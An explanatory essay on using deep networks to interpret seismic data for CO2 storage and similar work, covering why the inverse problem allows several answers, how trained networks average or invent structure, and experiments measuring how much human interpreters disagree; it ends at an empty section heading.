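# Expert review of deep-learning interpretations when the data allow more than one answer

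## How the subsurface is interpreted, and what networks and experts each do

Seismic interpretation means inferring how rocks are arranged underground from sound waves that bounce back from them. Oil and gas companies use it to find reservoirs, geothermal developers to find hot water, earthquake scientists to map faults, and companies that want to store carbon dioxide (CO2) to find rock that will hold the gas. People can see rock a kilometre down only along the narrow line of a well, so they have to infer the rest, and the same measurements often allow more than one interpretation. Since about 2018, deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples, have come to dominate research on the subject. They interpret a survey far faster than a person can, and usually give a single answer. Whether an expert still needs to check that answer depends on how much of it comes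 from the data.

### From a survey to a decision

When a company hopes to inject CO2 into a bed of sandstone on land, its contractors shake the ground with a vibrating machine, and rows of sensors called geophones record the waves that return from the boundaries between rocks. Processing specialists turn the recordings into a seismic image, usually three-dimensional. The main step, migration, moves each echo back to the place underground where it arose. Many research groups test their methods on one seismic image, the F3 survey in the Dutch North Sea. According to *CRACKS* (2024), a collection of fault labels for that survey, F3 covers 16 by 24 kilometres in 400 sections of 255 by 701 pixels, with each pixel representing roughly 25 metres of ground. That is more than 71 million pixels, but F3 is a small survey. *Subsurface Structure Analysis using Computational Interpretation and Learning*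 (AlRegib, Deriche and colleagues, 2018) lists it at under 500 megabytes, while some modern surveys run to terabytes.

An interpreter then traces structures on the image, mainly horizons, which are the boundaries between layers, and faults, which are surfaces along which the rock on one side has slipped past the rock on the other. The storage company cares most about the tight layer that should keep the CO2 down and any fault that cuts it. AlRegib and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. Before tracing anything, the interpreter assumes a geological model based on the data and the region's history. The interpreter then divides the image into zones, traces the structures in each, and revises the model accordingly, repeating the process until the model is plausible and reasonably accurate.

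Specialists next infer the properties of each rock layer from the seismic data. These are the speed of sound through it, its impedance (density multiplied by that speed, which governs how strongly a boundary reflects), and its porosity, the share of the rock that is open space and could hold CO2. They calibrate these estimates against well logs, which are measurements from instruments lowered down a borehole. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding*, a review of ten years of research on machine interpretation, that a property model can be no more reliable than the fault and layer interpretation it is built on.

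Someone eventually has to decide whether to store CO2 at a site. In December 2024, the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), which regulates offshore carbon storage in the UK, awarded the country's first storage permit to Endurance, a site off Teesside that could take up to 100 million tonnes of CO2 (*NSTA grants consent for carbon storage appraisal well*). According to a UK government (2024) environmental decision, the plan is to drill six wells into a saline aquifer, a body of porous rock full of salty water, in the Bunter Sandstone formation. Operators can also drill an appraisal well before they commit to a site. The energy company Eni drilled one at the Hewett field, also in the southern North Sea, which the NSTA called an important step towards assessing storage potential. An appraisal well lets operators observe the rock directly instead of inferring its properties, but only where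 they drill.

### Why one image allows several answers

A forward model calculates what sensors would record, given every layer and fault in the ground and the speed of waves through each rock. The physics of waves gives this calculation one definite result. Swaminadhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFWI3D*, ran a simplified version for 10,000 imaginary blocks of ground. For each block they computed how strongly every boundary would reflect sound, then blurred the result with a function that describes how an imaging system smears a single point. The resulting images resemble those from real surveys.

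Interpretation works backward from the data to the rocks, which is called the inverse problem. The problem is non-unique, meaning that several different subsurface models can fit the data equally well within its errors. For instance, two blocks of ground that differ only in details finer than the blur give the same blurred image. Full waveform inversion, the classical method of estimating rock speeds, starts from a guess, simulates the recordings that the guess would produce, compares them with the real ones, adjusts the guess, and repeats. Swaminadhan and colleagues describe it as non-unique and prone to settle on a wrong model when the starting guess is poor. In three dimensions it also takes a prohibitive amount of computation, which is much of the appeal of a network that goes from recordings to rock speeds in one pass.

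Dou and colleagues trace the ambiguity to three physical limits.

- **Bandwidth.** Seismic waves span a limited range of frequencies. A wave of 30 cycles per second in rock that carries sound at 3,000 metres per second is 100 metres long, so the echoes from the top and bottom of a ten-metre bed merge into one. Very low frequencies are also scarce, and the image therefore shows sharp changes between layers better than it shows slow trends with depth.
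- **Coverage.** Sources and sensors occupy a finite patch of the surface, and some of the sound never returns to it. Salt bodies and fractured zones cast shadows on the layers beneath them and can produce patterns that look like faults where there are none.
- **Noise.** Vibrations and scattered waves that have nothing to do with the target end up in the recordings.

Older surveys often have all of these problems at once. In *An AI-assisted conditioning and geological interpretation workflow*, Carpentier, van Wees and colleagues (2026) wanted to map shallow Dutch layers for geothermal energy and heat storage. Much of the data came from oil and gas exploration, which aimed at deeper rock, and the upper part of their Waalwijk survey was noisy and full of gaps. They filled the gaps with a network that generates patterns to match the surroundings. This made the layers easier to follow, but a layer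 traced through a filled gap is based there on the network's training and the neighbouring rock, because no sound came back from that spot.

### Two kinds of network

Networks enter the workflow at two places, and they do different jobs there.

An image-labelling network takes a seismic image and assigns each point a class, or a probability of belonging to it, such as fault or no fault, salt or no salt, or one of several rock types. Specialists call the rock-type classes seismic facies, meaning zones with a similar reflection pattern, which usually reflects how the sediment was laid down. A variant assigns each point a relative geological age, from which software can extract any number of horizons. FaultSeg3D, which Xinming Wu, a co-author of the 2026 review, published with others in 2019, became the model for later fault-detection networks. Faults often fill less than 2% of a volume, so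 a network that labelled every point "no fault" would be more than 98% accurate without finding any faults. Wu's group corrected for this by giving the rare fault points more weight during training.

A property-estimating network returns a number at each point, such as a speed or an impedance. Some work directly from the recordings. Fangshu Yang and Jianwei Ma, whose 2019 paper is the most cited property study in the review, trained one to produce a model of rock speeds from seismic data without the guess-and-adjust cycle. Others use the finished image and data from any available wells. Dou and colleagues find that these networks do best on speed and impedance, which have a direct physical link to reflections. Porosity is harder to estimate, and for quantities such as resistivity or rock type, networks often fail to learn a relationship that carries over from one area to another.

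Dou and colleagues tested a property network on synthetic ground, giving it a seismic volume and a varying number of well logs. The network accounted for about 75% of the variation in the true values with 4 logs and about 86% with 25. Its accuracy would be lower on real ground, since the test volumes came from the same generator as the training volumes. But the improvement with more logs is what one would expect if the seismic image alone allows more than one answer.

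### Where the training examples come from

A network needs examples with answers attached, and one of the two ways to get them is to have people draw the answers on real images. Fault labels made this way take a long time to produce and are highly uncertain, according to *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021), and experienced interpreters often disagree about the same image. People also tend to label one flat section at a time, so a fault drawn on one section may not line up with its continuation on the next.

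The alternative is to train on synthetic geology. In *GeoFWI3D* a program stacks 20 to 40 layers, bends them, cuts the faulted blocks with 4 to 12 faults, and inserts one to five bodies of salt in some blocks. Because the program places every fault, the labels are exact. The 2021 calibration study used the same approach for faults, and added random noise and some images without faults so that the network would be less inclined to find faults everywhere. However, a generator covers only the geology that its designers thought to include. Their choices of fault style, layer count and salt shape become the network's prior, meaning its assumptions about the ground before any data arrive, and the people who later use the network may never have examined those choices. Dou and colleagues conclude that no existing generator covers the range of structures, artefacts and noise in real surveys, and that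 networks trained only on synthetic data therefore lose accuracy on field data.

Many teams now mix the two. Carpentier and colleagues used a fault network that its developers had trained on synthetic faults and then adjusted with labels from about 1% of the F3 sections. For the horizons in their Leeuwarden survey, they needed labels on only 11 sections, also about 1%. These labels came from an existing national model of the shallow subsurface, which is based on boreholes alone. In many places the national model's boundaries did not match the local reflections, and the network reproduced the mismatch across the whole survey. People then redrew the boundaries with a tool that snaps a line to the nearest reflection peak. After the team retrained the network, the top of the target formation followed its reflection.

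Scoring the original network against its original labels would have counted the mistake as correct. The correction, which snaps to a peak, assumes that the edge of the formation produces a reflection there. Carpentier and colleagues support the corrected map mainly by its fit to the reflections and its geological plausibility, which are reasonable grounds but not independent evidence.

In the subsurface, ground truth (the known correct answer) exists only along wells, and Dou and colleagues say that real surveys with dense and dependable labels essentially do not exist. Their benchmark therefore uses synthetic volumes, and they describe its scores as an upper bound on what a method can do. The best of six fault-detection networks reached an overlap of 0.75 with the true faults, where 1 is a perfect match. (Faults are thin sheets, so a shift of one or two sample points lowers the score a lot.)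 Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they developed several of the competing methods, including the winner.

### Uncertainty in the data, the network and the concept

Suppose the image of the storage site shows reflections that break off along a steep line inside the tight layer above the sandstone. Three things about that break may be unknown.

The echoes may be too blurred to show whether the layer is offset by ten metres or merely bends. This uncertainty comes from the data, so more training cannot remove it, though a new survey with better coverage might.

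The network itself is another source of uncertainty. If its training set held few examples like this one, a second network trained on different examples, or the same design with a different random start, could give a quite different probability. Developers estimate this uncertainty by running an ensemble, which is a group of networks or repeated runs of one, and measuring how much the outputs differ. More and better training examples reduce it.

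Conceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about which geological explanation is correct. A break in the image might be a fault, the edge of a buried river channel, or an imaging artefact. If it is a fault, it might join another a kilometre away to form one long fault, or the two might be separate. These alternatives could imply quite different leakage risks for a CO2 store, and an interpreter could draw any of them with crisp lines.

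In practice the three kinds of uncertainty overlap, since poor data fit more explanations, but methods exist for separating the first two. Dou and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Runhai Feng and co-workers ran a fault network on F3 many times, with random parts of the network switched off, to obtain separate maps of data and network uncertainty. Neither map measures uncertainty about the concept, because every run chooses between the same two labels. Dou and colleagues argue that interpreters need the probability of a geological event, such as whether a fault is continuous or whether two horizons on either side of it are the same layer. They also found no workflow that carries uncertainty about faults into estimates of rock properties.

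### What an expert brings

Much of the information that interpreters use to choose between explanations is not in the seismic image. They know whether the region was stretched or squeezed, and when, so they can judge which fault patterns are likely. Wells show which rock a reflection corresponds to, at least where the well was drilled.

Geological rules also help. A fault has to displace the layers it cuts, and younger layers lie on older ones unless something has overturned them. Dou and colleagues observe that people use such rules to judge plausibility, but that the rules are still almost absent from the training objectives of networks. Ordinary training therefore doesn't prevent a network from drawing a fault that displaces no layers. This gap could close, since parts of it are an engineering problem. Some teams already build layer order into their models, and others are starting to supply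 regional geology as text.

Responsibility is harder to automate. In the environmental decision on Endurance, one official makes a recommendation to another and concludes, in the first person, that the project would have no significant effects on the environment. The decision does not cover the interpretation of the seismic data, but it illustrates the form such decisions take, in which a person puts their judgement on record and can be asked to defend it.

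Carpentier and colleagues note that people using conventional tools interpret only a small part of a three-dimensional survey, while a network covers all of it. A network also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, which is useful for comparing surveys over time. But its errors can be consistent too, as they were for the Leeuwarden horizons before people redrew the labels.

### How close networks are to routine use

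In a 2026 review of 652 papers from 2015 to 2025, 478 of which use machine learning, Dou, Wu and colleagues concluded that only fault interpretation has come close to stable, large-scale use in practice. For most other tasks, including salt, channels, rock types and properties, they found no mature system that supports large-scale operational use. Most models need retraining for each new survey before their accuracy is acceptable. Fault networks are also weak on deep faults with faint reflections, sideways-slipping fault systems with many branches, and strongly compressed rock. On noisy data they can produce large numbers of false faults.

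The reviewers expect a network to produce a first interpretation of the whole volume with a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty, and experts to spend their time where that uncertainty is highest. They do not see full automation as the near-term target. Densely spaced small faults illustrate why they favor combining networks with expert review, since there are too many faults for people to correct one by one and full automation is still unreliable.

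This judgement is based on published research, and companies may have better tools that they do not publish. But the reviewers build such networks themselves, and some work in industry, so any bias is probably towards optimism. Carpentier and colleagues, writing a few months later, sound more confident and call their Dutch workflow mature enough for applied projects. But they too describe human correction as essential, and say that experienced interpreters must still validate the geological meaning of the units and faults the networks predict.

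## Theory: what a network returns when several answers fit the data

A better network would avoid some of the mistakes that reviewers find, but others come from the measurement and would remain however good the network became. A little algebra shows how the measurement causes these mistakes and what they look like.

### Differences that leave no trace in the data

A measurement can be written as d = Gm. The list m holds numbers describing the ground, d is the list of recorded data, and G is the forward model, written as a table of weights that turns m into d.

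Suppose a sound wave travels straight down through two beds, and a sensor records only the total travel time, 10 milliseconds. The wave might have spent 4 milliseconds in the upper bed and 6 in the lower, or 6 in the upper and 4 in the lower. These two models differ by n = (2, −2), which adds nothing to the total, so Gn = 0. Then G(m + n) = Gm + Gn = d, so m and m + n give exactly the same data. Repeating the survey a hundred times with perfect sensors would give 10 milliseconds every time.

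Mathematicians call the set of all such n the null space, or kernel, of G. Any survey with fewer measurements than unknowns has one. In seismic data, slow trends with depth and much of the detail inside very thin beds lie in or near it.

Noise lets more models fit the same recording. If noise can shift a recording by up to some amount ε, then two models whose clean recordings differ by less than 2ε can produce the same noisy one. The same idea applies to real wave physics, which is nonlinear, so G is usually a simulation and cannot be written as a table of weights. *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) works with the feasible set, which is every model that could have produced a given recording under some allowed noise.

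### Why the output is an average

Developers often train property-estimating networks on squared error, the square of the gap between the network's output and the true value. A network of this type gives one output for each input. If the training set contains several different grounds with the same data d, one output has to serve for all of them. For any output a, the expected penalty is

E[(m − a)² | d] = Var(m | d) + (a − E[m | d])².

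The first term on the right is the spread of the true values that go with d, which the network can't change. The second is zero when a equals E[m | d], the mean of the posterior, which is the average of the models that fit, weighted by how probable each one is. *Uncertainty Prediction Neural Network (UpNet)* (2024), a paper on satellite measurements, proves that a network trained on squared error converges to this mean if the training set is large enough and training finds the best weights. Real networks only approximate these conditions, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of measurement.

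An average is a sensible answer when the models that fit are all similar. It can be a bad one when they aren't, as an example from electrical surveying shows. CO2 conducts electricity poorly, so sandstone that holds it is more resistive than sandstone full of salty water. Suppose that a storage company runs an electrical survey to find out how thick the CO2-filled layer is. When a resistive layer is thin compared with its depth and lies between better conductors, the survey responds mainly to its thickness multiplied by its resistivity. Geophysicists call this the principle of equivalence. (For a thin conductive layer, the quantity that matters is thickness divided by resistivity.)

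A layer 10 metres thick at 200 ohm-metres and a layer 40 metres thick at 50 ohm-metres both have a thickness-resistivity product of 2,000. Suppose the two are equally common in the training set. If the network outputs 10 metres, it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 30 metres the other half, for an average squared error of 450. If it outputs 25 metres, it is always wrong by 15 metres, for an average squared error of 225. Training therefore pushes the network towards 25 metres and, by the same arithmetic, 125 ohm-metres. Their product is 3,125, which is over 50% too high. The reported layer would not have produced the data, and no layer like it occurred in training.

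An error bar doesn't fix this. "25 m plus or minus 15 m" gives the spread correctly, but most readers would take it to mean that 25 metres is the best estimate and that nearby values are almost as likely. In this example those values are impossible. Separate error bars also lose the link between thickness and resistivity. Ranges of 10 to 40 metres and 50 to 200 ohm-metres seem to allow 40 metres at 200 ohm-metres, a product of 8,000, which the data rule out.

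An ensemble could make things worse, because each well-trained member would output roughly 25 metres and the members would agree closely. Disagreement between networks of this type measures how much the training left undetermined, which here is almost nothing.

If developers train the network on the logarithms of thickness and resistivity, the average it returns becomes 20 metres at 100 ohm-metres. Their product is 2,000, so the answer passes any check against the data, but it matches neither of the two real layers. If developers use absolute error instead of squared error, every output between 10 and 40 metres has the same average penalty when the two types are equally common, and a slight majority of one type in the training set moves the output all the way to that type. The output would then be a realistic layer, with no sign of the alternative.

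When the forward model is linear, a check against the data would not reveal the problem either, because the average of any models that fit the data exactly also fits exactly. In the travel-time example, the average of (4, 6) and (6, 4) is (5, 5), which still adds up to 10 milliseconds.

### A fault at A or at B

With enough examples, the standard training objective leads an image-labelling network to output the probability of each label at each point, given the image. Suppose a seismic image is consistent with a single fault cutting the tight layer above the CO2 at either A or B, and the two locations are equally likely. The ideal network outputs a probability of 0.5 along both A and B, so a reader sees two faint faults.

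The same map would come out of quite different situations:

| How the faults at A and B are related | Both exist | Exactly one exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one fault, at A or at B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each may exist, independently of the other | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| They are parts of one system, so both exist or neither does | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The storage company mostly wants to know whether any fault cuts the layer. The probability that one does is 100% in the first row, 75% in the second and 50% in the third, yet the map is identical in all three. Calibration wouldn't help, because a fault lies at A half the time in every row. Turning the map into a yes-or-no picture wouldn't help either. The software would draw both faults or neither, depending on how it treats a value of exactly 0.5, and in the first row both pictures are certainly wrong.

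The missing information is the joint probability, which is the probability of each combination of labels. It is hard to store and even harder to learn. One section of the F3 survey has about 179,000 pixels and therefore about 16 billion pairs, and pairs are only the simplest combinations. A practical alternative is a network that generates complete interpretations one at a time. If such a network had learned the first row correctly, about half of its interpretations would show a fault at A, the rest would show one at B, and none would show both. An interpreter could then see that A and B exclude each other, but it is a big assumption that the network has learned the row correctly.

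The joint probability also matters over longer distances. A two-kilometre fault might leak differently from two shorter faults with a gap between them. A map with probabilities of 0.7 along most of the line and 0.5 in the middle does little to distinguish the two cases, because separate probabilities at each point don't show whether the middle and the ends vary together.

### What more training data adds

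A natural response is to train on more examples. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with new data, shows what this can achieve. The posterior probability of a model is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it would produce the data. If m and m + n produce the same data, the second factor is the same for both and cancels:

p(m + n | d) / p(m | d) = p(m + n) / p(m).

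So the survey doesn't change the odds between the two models. In the layer example, the network learned even odds because the training set contained equal numbers of each type. If nine out of ten layers in the training set were thin, the network would return 13 metres at 185 ohm-metres from the same recording. The standard deviation of the thickness would fall from 15 metres to 9, making the output look more certain. Training on a million more examples from the same source would only bring its answer closer to 13 metres.

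This is useful if the training set resembles the survey area. If thick layers are the common ones in the survey area, the network is confidently wrong, and a larger training set would make its wrong answer more precise.

More examples do help a network extract information that is already in the data. For example, thick layers might tend to occur near a certain kind of fault that leaves evidence in the recordings. A larger training set could let the network learn that connection, which would legitimately change the odds, though this assumes the connection also holds in the new area. The extra well logs that Dou and colleagues gave their property network were different because each log was a new measurement of the ground in question.

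### A limit on accuracy for any method

Non-uniqueness sets a lower bound on the worst-case error, which can be calculated without reference to any particular network. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues define the kernel size of a problem as the greatest distance between two models that could have produced the same data. They prove that the worst-case error of any method is at least half the kernel size. In the two-layer example, the kernel size for thickness is 30 metres, so every method is wrong by at least 15 metres in at least one case. The method that achieves this bound returns the centre of the feasible set, which here is 25 metres.

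This optimum is a compromise because the proof measures error as the distance from the truth to the farthest answer a method offers. If the truth is either 10 metres or 40, a report of "either 10 metres or 40" therefore has an error of 30 metres, twice that of the midpoint, though it is much more useful to a company deciding where to drill.

Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average error, and *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) gives a way to compute such a bound from the forward model and a sample of possible ground structures. A developer could use it to tell whether a poor score comes from the network or from the survey. But the sample has to include awkward cases such as 40-metre layers, or the calculated bound will be too low.

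### Theorems on invented structure

A network that avoids averaging the possible answers can instead add realistic details that aren't there. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; peer-reviewed version 2025) shows how this happens in methods that reconstruct an image from indirect measurements.

Their first theorem concerns a detail that is large in the image but barely changes the data. Suppose a network reconstructs an image containing this detail to within a small error δ, and the detail changes the data by no more than δ. The network is then given data from the same image without the detail, plus noise of up to δ. The two inputs differ by at most 2δ. If the network's output changes by at most L times any change in its input, the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The new output is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of the image *with* the detail. The network adds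 the detail to an image that lacks it because it reconstructs the detail correctly when it is present.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated brain scan that used 20% of the full measurements. They added two artificial details to a brain image, one in the null space and one with a strong effect on the data, and trained a network to recover the image. When they gave the network data from the clean brain, it drew the null-space detail but not the other. They built this example to illustrate the theorem, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

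They also prove that if a network correctly recovers two different images from nearly identical data, it must be unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the data causes a large change in its output. A network that returned 10 metres for one layer and 40 for the other would have to change its answer by 30 metres in response to a difference no larger than the noise, so the noise would determine the answer. They further show that ordinary random noise can trigger such failures with nonzero probability.

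*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to nonlinear forward models with additive noise, which makes it more relevant to seismic waves. If a method's outputs are realistic and reproduce the data to within the noise, any details it invents must have little effect on the data and be no larger than the kernel size. But if its answers to one recording span a much narrower range than the models that fit, it must invent structure for at least one of those models. For the two layers, a method that always returned 10 metres at 200 ohm-metres would give a realistic answer that fits the data, but it would be wrong whenever the layer was 40 metres thick.

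Iagaru and colleagues also find that adding random noise to the training inputs, a common way to make networks steadier, doesn't protect against this, though it may reduce invention by making the network less accurate on the cases it had learned too well. They tested their methods on handwritten digits, brain scans and satellite images. They list geophysical imaging as a field that meets their assumptions, but did not run a seismic test.

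### Whether physics, wells and better priors remove the ambiguity

Dou and colleagues argue that progress depends on building physical constraints, geological priors and human expertise into networks. If these additions removed the ambiguity, the case for expert review would be much weaker. But they differ a lot in how much ambiguity they can remove.

Developers can add a physics constraint, which penalises a network when its output, put through the forward model, doesn't reproduce the data. This would rule out 25 metres at 125 ohm-metres. It would not distinguish between the two real layers or exclude 20 metres at 100 ohm-metres, because all three have a product of 2,000. By definition, a difference in the null space doesn't affect the fit. The theorem of Iagaru and colleagues about tightly clustered answers applies to exactly the methods that satisfy this constraint.

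Wells and other surveys can remove the ambiguity because they add rows to G, and two models that predict the same data under the old rows may predict different data under the new ones. A well through the layer measures its thickness directly. A seismic survey might also be enough. As a rule of thumb, the echoes from the top and bottom of a bed separate once the bed is thicker than a quarter of a wavelength, which is 25 metres for a 100-metre wave. The 40-metre layer would therefore produce two echoes and the 10-metre layer one. If the choice were between 10 metres and 20, the echoes would merge in both cases, and the company would need the well. Between wells, the answer would still depend on an assumption about how fast the layer changes.

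A strong enough prior can also give a unique answer. If geologists knew that no sandstone bed in the area was thicker than 15 metres, only the thin layer would remain. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues prove that when the designer knows the set of images that the true one comes from, there are networks that achieve small errors on that set and do not invent structure.

The disagreement is about whether anyone knows the set of plausible structures for the ground. Hospitals can learn what brains look like by scanning many of them in full. Nobody has a fully observed block of rock from a kilometre down, so the set comes from geological reasoning, from generators such as the one behind *GeoFWI3D*, or from earlier interpretations. These sources are worth using, but mistakes in them are hard to detect. If a prior wrongly excludes 40-metre layers, the output still fits the data perfectly, and it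 would fit more data of the same kind just as well.

Of the three, only new measurements reduce the ambiguity without an added assumption, and they do so only near where they were taken. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) argues that conventional networks are not suited to unstable problems, in which small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. It proposes building stabilising assumptions into the network to make these problems solvable.

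### Whether an expert's assumptions are better

None of this shows that a geologist would do better than a network. The theorems of Gottschling, Antun and colleagues mostly cover any method of turning data into an image, including older ones that use no machine learning. The limit on accuracy also applies to a person who has only the same data. An interpreter who has spent twenty years in basins with thin layers would probably choose 10 metres, for much the same reason that a network trained there would return 13. The theory also does not show how common or large the errors are in real surveys, because its limits concern the worst case, or an average over possible grounds that somebody had to list.

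Human experts have some advantages over a network. They can answer "A or B, but not both" or recommend drilling a well. They may also know that a nearby quarry exposes the same sandstone at a thickness of 12 metres. But these advantages come from extra information and a freer form of answer, and a developer could in principle give a network both. Experiments are needed to determine whether experts' priors are more accurate than learned ones.

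A reviewer who has only the network's output and the data it used can catch a layer whose product is 3,125 when the survey measured 2,000. But to choose between the 10-metre layer and the 40-metre one, the reviewer needs information that the network didn't have.

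## Experiments on human interpreters: how far experts disagree, and what improves them

Expert reviewers know things about rocks that a network doesn't, but that knowledge helps a company only if it leads to better interpretations. Researchers can test this by giving many geoscientists the same data and comparing their answers. Most of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators at Scottish universities, and Clare Bond, a structural geologist at the University of Aberdeen, co-authored nearly all of it.

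### One image, 412 interpretations

Marking an interpretation right or wrong requires knowing what is in the ground. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, therefore used a model whose geology they had made up. In it, a block of layered rock slid down a fault while new sediment settled on top, and compression later pushed the block back up, a sequence geologists call inversion.

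The researchers calculated a seismic image from the model and printed it on A4 paper with a questionnaire on the back. In 2005 and 2006 they collected 412 interpretations at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. Each participant drew one interpretation and got almost no background information. The researchers mentioned on the questionnaire that the image came from a forward model, but few participants seemed to notice.

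| Geological explanation | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Compression only (thrust faults) | 26% |
| Inversion (the explanation in the model) | 21% |
| Rising salt or mud | 8% |
| Stretching only | 6% |
| Something else, such as a buried reef | 5% |
| Sideways slip | 2% |
| Unclear | 32% |

Only about 10% placed the inversion on a single structure, as in the model. The rest of the 21% put stretching in one place and compression in another.

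Bond and colleagues write that 79% of participants applied the wrong concept, but that figure includes the 32% whose concept they couldn't identify. To keep their own bias out of the sorting, they assigned a concept only when they saw clear evidence, such as arrows, offset layers or written notes. Some people in the unclear group may therefore have had the correct concept, inversion, in mind. It is safer to say that 47% clearly applied a wrong concept, and that 31% of the participants whose concept was clear applied the right one.

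Participants also disagreed about which features were present. About two-thirds marked each of the two main fault segments, but only 23% marked all three main strands. A patch with almost no signal was marked by 62%, although the model contained only a small fault branch there. Many of them labelled it rising gas, salt or mud. At a CO2 storage site, a reviewer who saw a column of gas above the reservoir would probably suspect a leak.

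Years of experience made no difference. Students and people with more than 15 years in the field were both wrong 76% of the time, counting unclear answers as wrong. Speciality had a small effect at most. Among thrust specialists, 29% drew thrusts, against 27% of everyone else. The gap was wider for specialists in stretched regions, 10% against 3%, but not all such differences were statistically significant. Two participants with more than 15 years' experience marked the same features near the top of the image as faults, although the model has no faults there. One, a thrust specialist, attributed them to compression, and the other, a specialist in stretching, attributed them to stretching.

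This test was harder than ordinary work in some ways. Interpreters normally know which region a survey covers, which many participants asked about, and they have other data and time to test a first idea. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that several geologically sound explanations fit the image, so some answers marked wrong were reasonable but differed from the model. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how often a working team gets a real survey right. The spread of explanations is more informative, because it shows how much of an interpretation comes from the person when the image doesn't settle the question.

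Three of the four researchers worked for Midland Valley Exploration, which develops software for testing structural models and helped to fund the study. The company could therefore benefit from the paper's recommendation of more testing, though this doesn't undermine the counts.

### What the more successful interpreters did

The techniques people used mattered more than their experience. Bond and colleagues counted how many each person used, such as tracing layers, marking faults, adding notes and sketching how the structure formed. Of the people who used one technique, 13% recognised the inversion, compared with 25% of those who used two and 52% of those who used three. Only two people used four, and both recognised it. The researchers think the count mostly reflects how critically each person examined the data.

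Bond, Lunn and colleagues (2012), in *What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?*, looked more closely at 184 participants who rated themselves as proficient or specialist in structural geology. Just over a third got the right answer. Those with a master's degree or doctorate were more accurate, regardless of years of experience. The 18 people who checked whether the structure they drew was geometrically possible and could have developed over time were almost three times as likely to be right as the others.

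*Structural model creation*, a later paper by Bond, Johnson and Ellis, gives the counts behind this. Of the 18 people who showed evidence of thinking about the geological history, 17 (94%) were right. The paper reports an odds ratio of 40.51 and describes these people as "more than 40 times more likely" to be right, which overstates the effect. Their odds of being right were 17 to 1, so the ratio implies odds of about 0.4 to 1 for the comparison group, or a chance of roughly 30%. A 94% chance is only about three times that.

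A threefold difference is still large, but the 184 were part of the original 412, so this is a closer look at the first experiment, not a second one. The 18 also chose to check the history, and people who do that may be better geologists to begin with.

The check itself would plausibly help by exposing problems that someone who only traces lines may never notice. While a block slides down a fault, it collects more sediment than the rock beside it, so layers that formed during the movement are thicker on the lowered side. An interpreter who draws a plain thrust fault there, and then has to explain how the structure formed from flat layers, can't account for the thicker layers by compression alone and has to reconsider the interpretation.

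*Structural model creation* also describes a test in which 19 geologists, mainly from the mining industry, interpreted the same invented ground without a seismic image. They had 20 minutes, 11 boreholes with the rock units and faults marked, surface measurements and a list of the region's layers. Thirteen recognised the inversion, compared with about one in five of those who saw the image. Bond and colleagues suggest that boreholes force people to reason because they have to decide how to connect each layer across blank paper, whereas on an image they can follow a reflection by eye.

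That may be true, but we can't tell from this experiment, because the borehole group had information that the image group lacked, including identified faults. Many of them were also used to rocks with complicated histories, and all had signed up for a workshop on modelling structural evolution. Three of the seven who interpreted data every day were right, compared with eight of the nine who did so weekly or monthly. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the earlier finding that practice alone doesn't make someone accurate.

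### A randomised trial of writing down the history

After a survey of 444 experienced geoscientists, Macrae, Bond and colleagues ran a trial to test whether considering the geological history makes people better interpreters. The trial, published in 2016 in *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, assigned people to consider that history.

Both used a real image from the UK North Sea, for which nobody knows the right answer. In place of a known answer, the researchers used separate interpretations by five leading experts, who had a median of 24.5 years of experience. All five interpretations differed. Four of the experts thought the region had been stretched, and the fifth disagreed. All five drew salt, but one didn't think it important enough to list as a key feature. Each interpretation fitted the data and geological rules, and Macrae and colleagues accept that any of them could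 be correct.

Each expert listed six to nine key features, and a participant's score was the number of features that matched one expert's list. The 444 participants had a median score of 3. Most spent about ten minutes on the task, and 57% wrote nothing on the image. Only five people tried to explain how the geology of the whole section had developed.

Participants who wrote about time did better, even if they only noted that a layer had formed while a fault was moving. Their odds of a higher score were 4.46 times those of other participants, after allowing for the other significant factors (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 8.00). Specialists in structural geology had 3.25 times the odds of people with basic knowledge. Spending longer on the image made no significant difference.

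For the trial, the researchers recruited 49 geoscientists from four oil and gas companies. Managers who didn't know the hypothesis randomly divided them into two groups, keeping experience roughly balanced. The control group received the same instruction as the survey participants, to interpret the whole image. The other group was told to focus on the geological evolution of the section and summarise it in writing.

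| | Control group | History group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 25 |
| Median experience | 20.5 years | 14 years |
| Median time taken | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Mean score | 2.54 | 4.12 |

The history group scored 62% higher, although it had less experience and finished sooner. If the instruction had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand trials (p = 0.002).

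In the control group, 83% said afterwards that they had considered the geological evolution, but only one person had done so by the researchers' definition. Managers also said that they already prompted their staff to consider it. An interpreter's assurance that they have done so is therefore weak evidence, and a reviewer could reasonably ask to see their reasoning about the evolution on paper.

The main weakness is that the score measures how closely participants matched five experts, so if all five shared a blind spot, a participant could score higher without getting closer to the truth. Part of the gain may also come from clearer records rather than better geology, because a scorer can credit a written note that a layer formed during stretching but may give nothing to someone who had the same thought and drew only a line. Only 14 of the 25 people in the history group wrote a history. They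 averaged 4.71, while the other 11, who described or explained their interpretations instead, averaged 3.36. With so few people, that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The 2007 experiment used an image with a known answer but let participants choose their own methods, whereas the North Sea trial assigned the method but had no known answer. The two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and both support writing the history down. I would be more confident if someone repeated the randomised trial on an invented section with a known answer, which would cost little.

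### How far a fault can move

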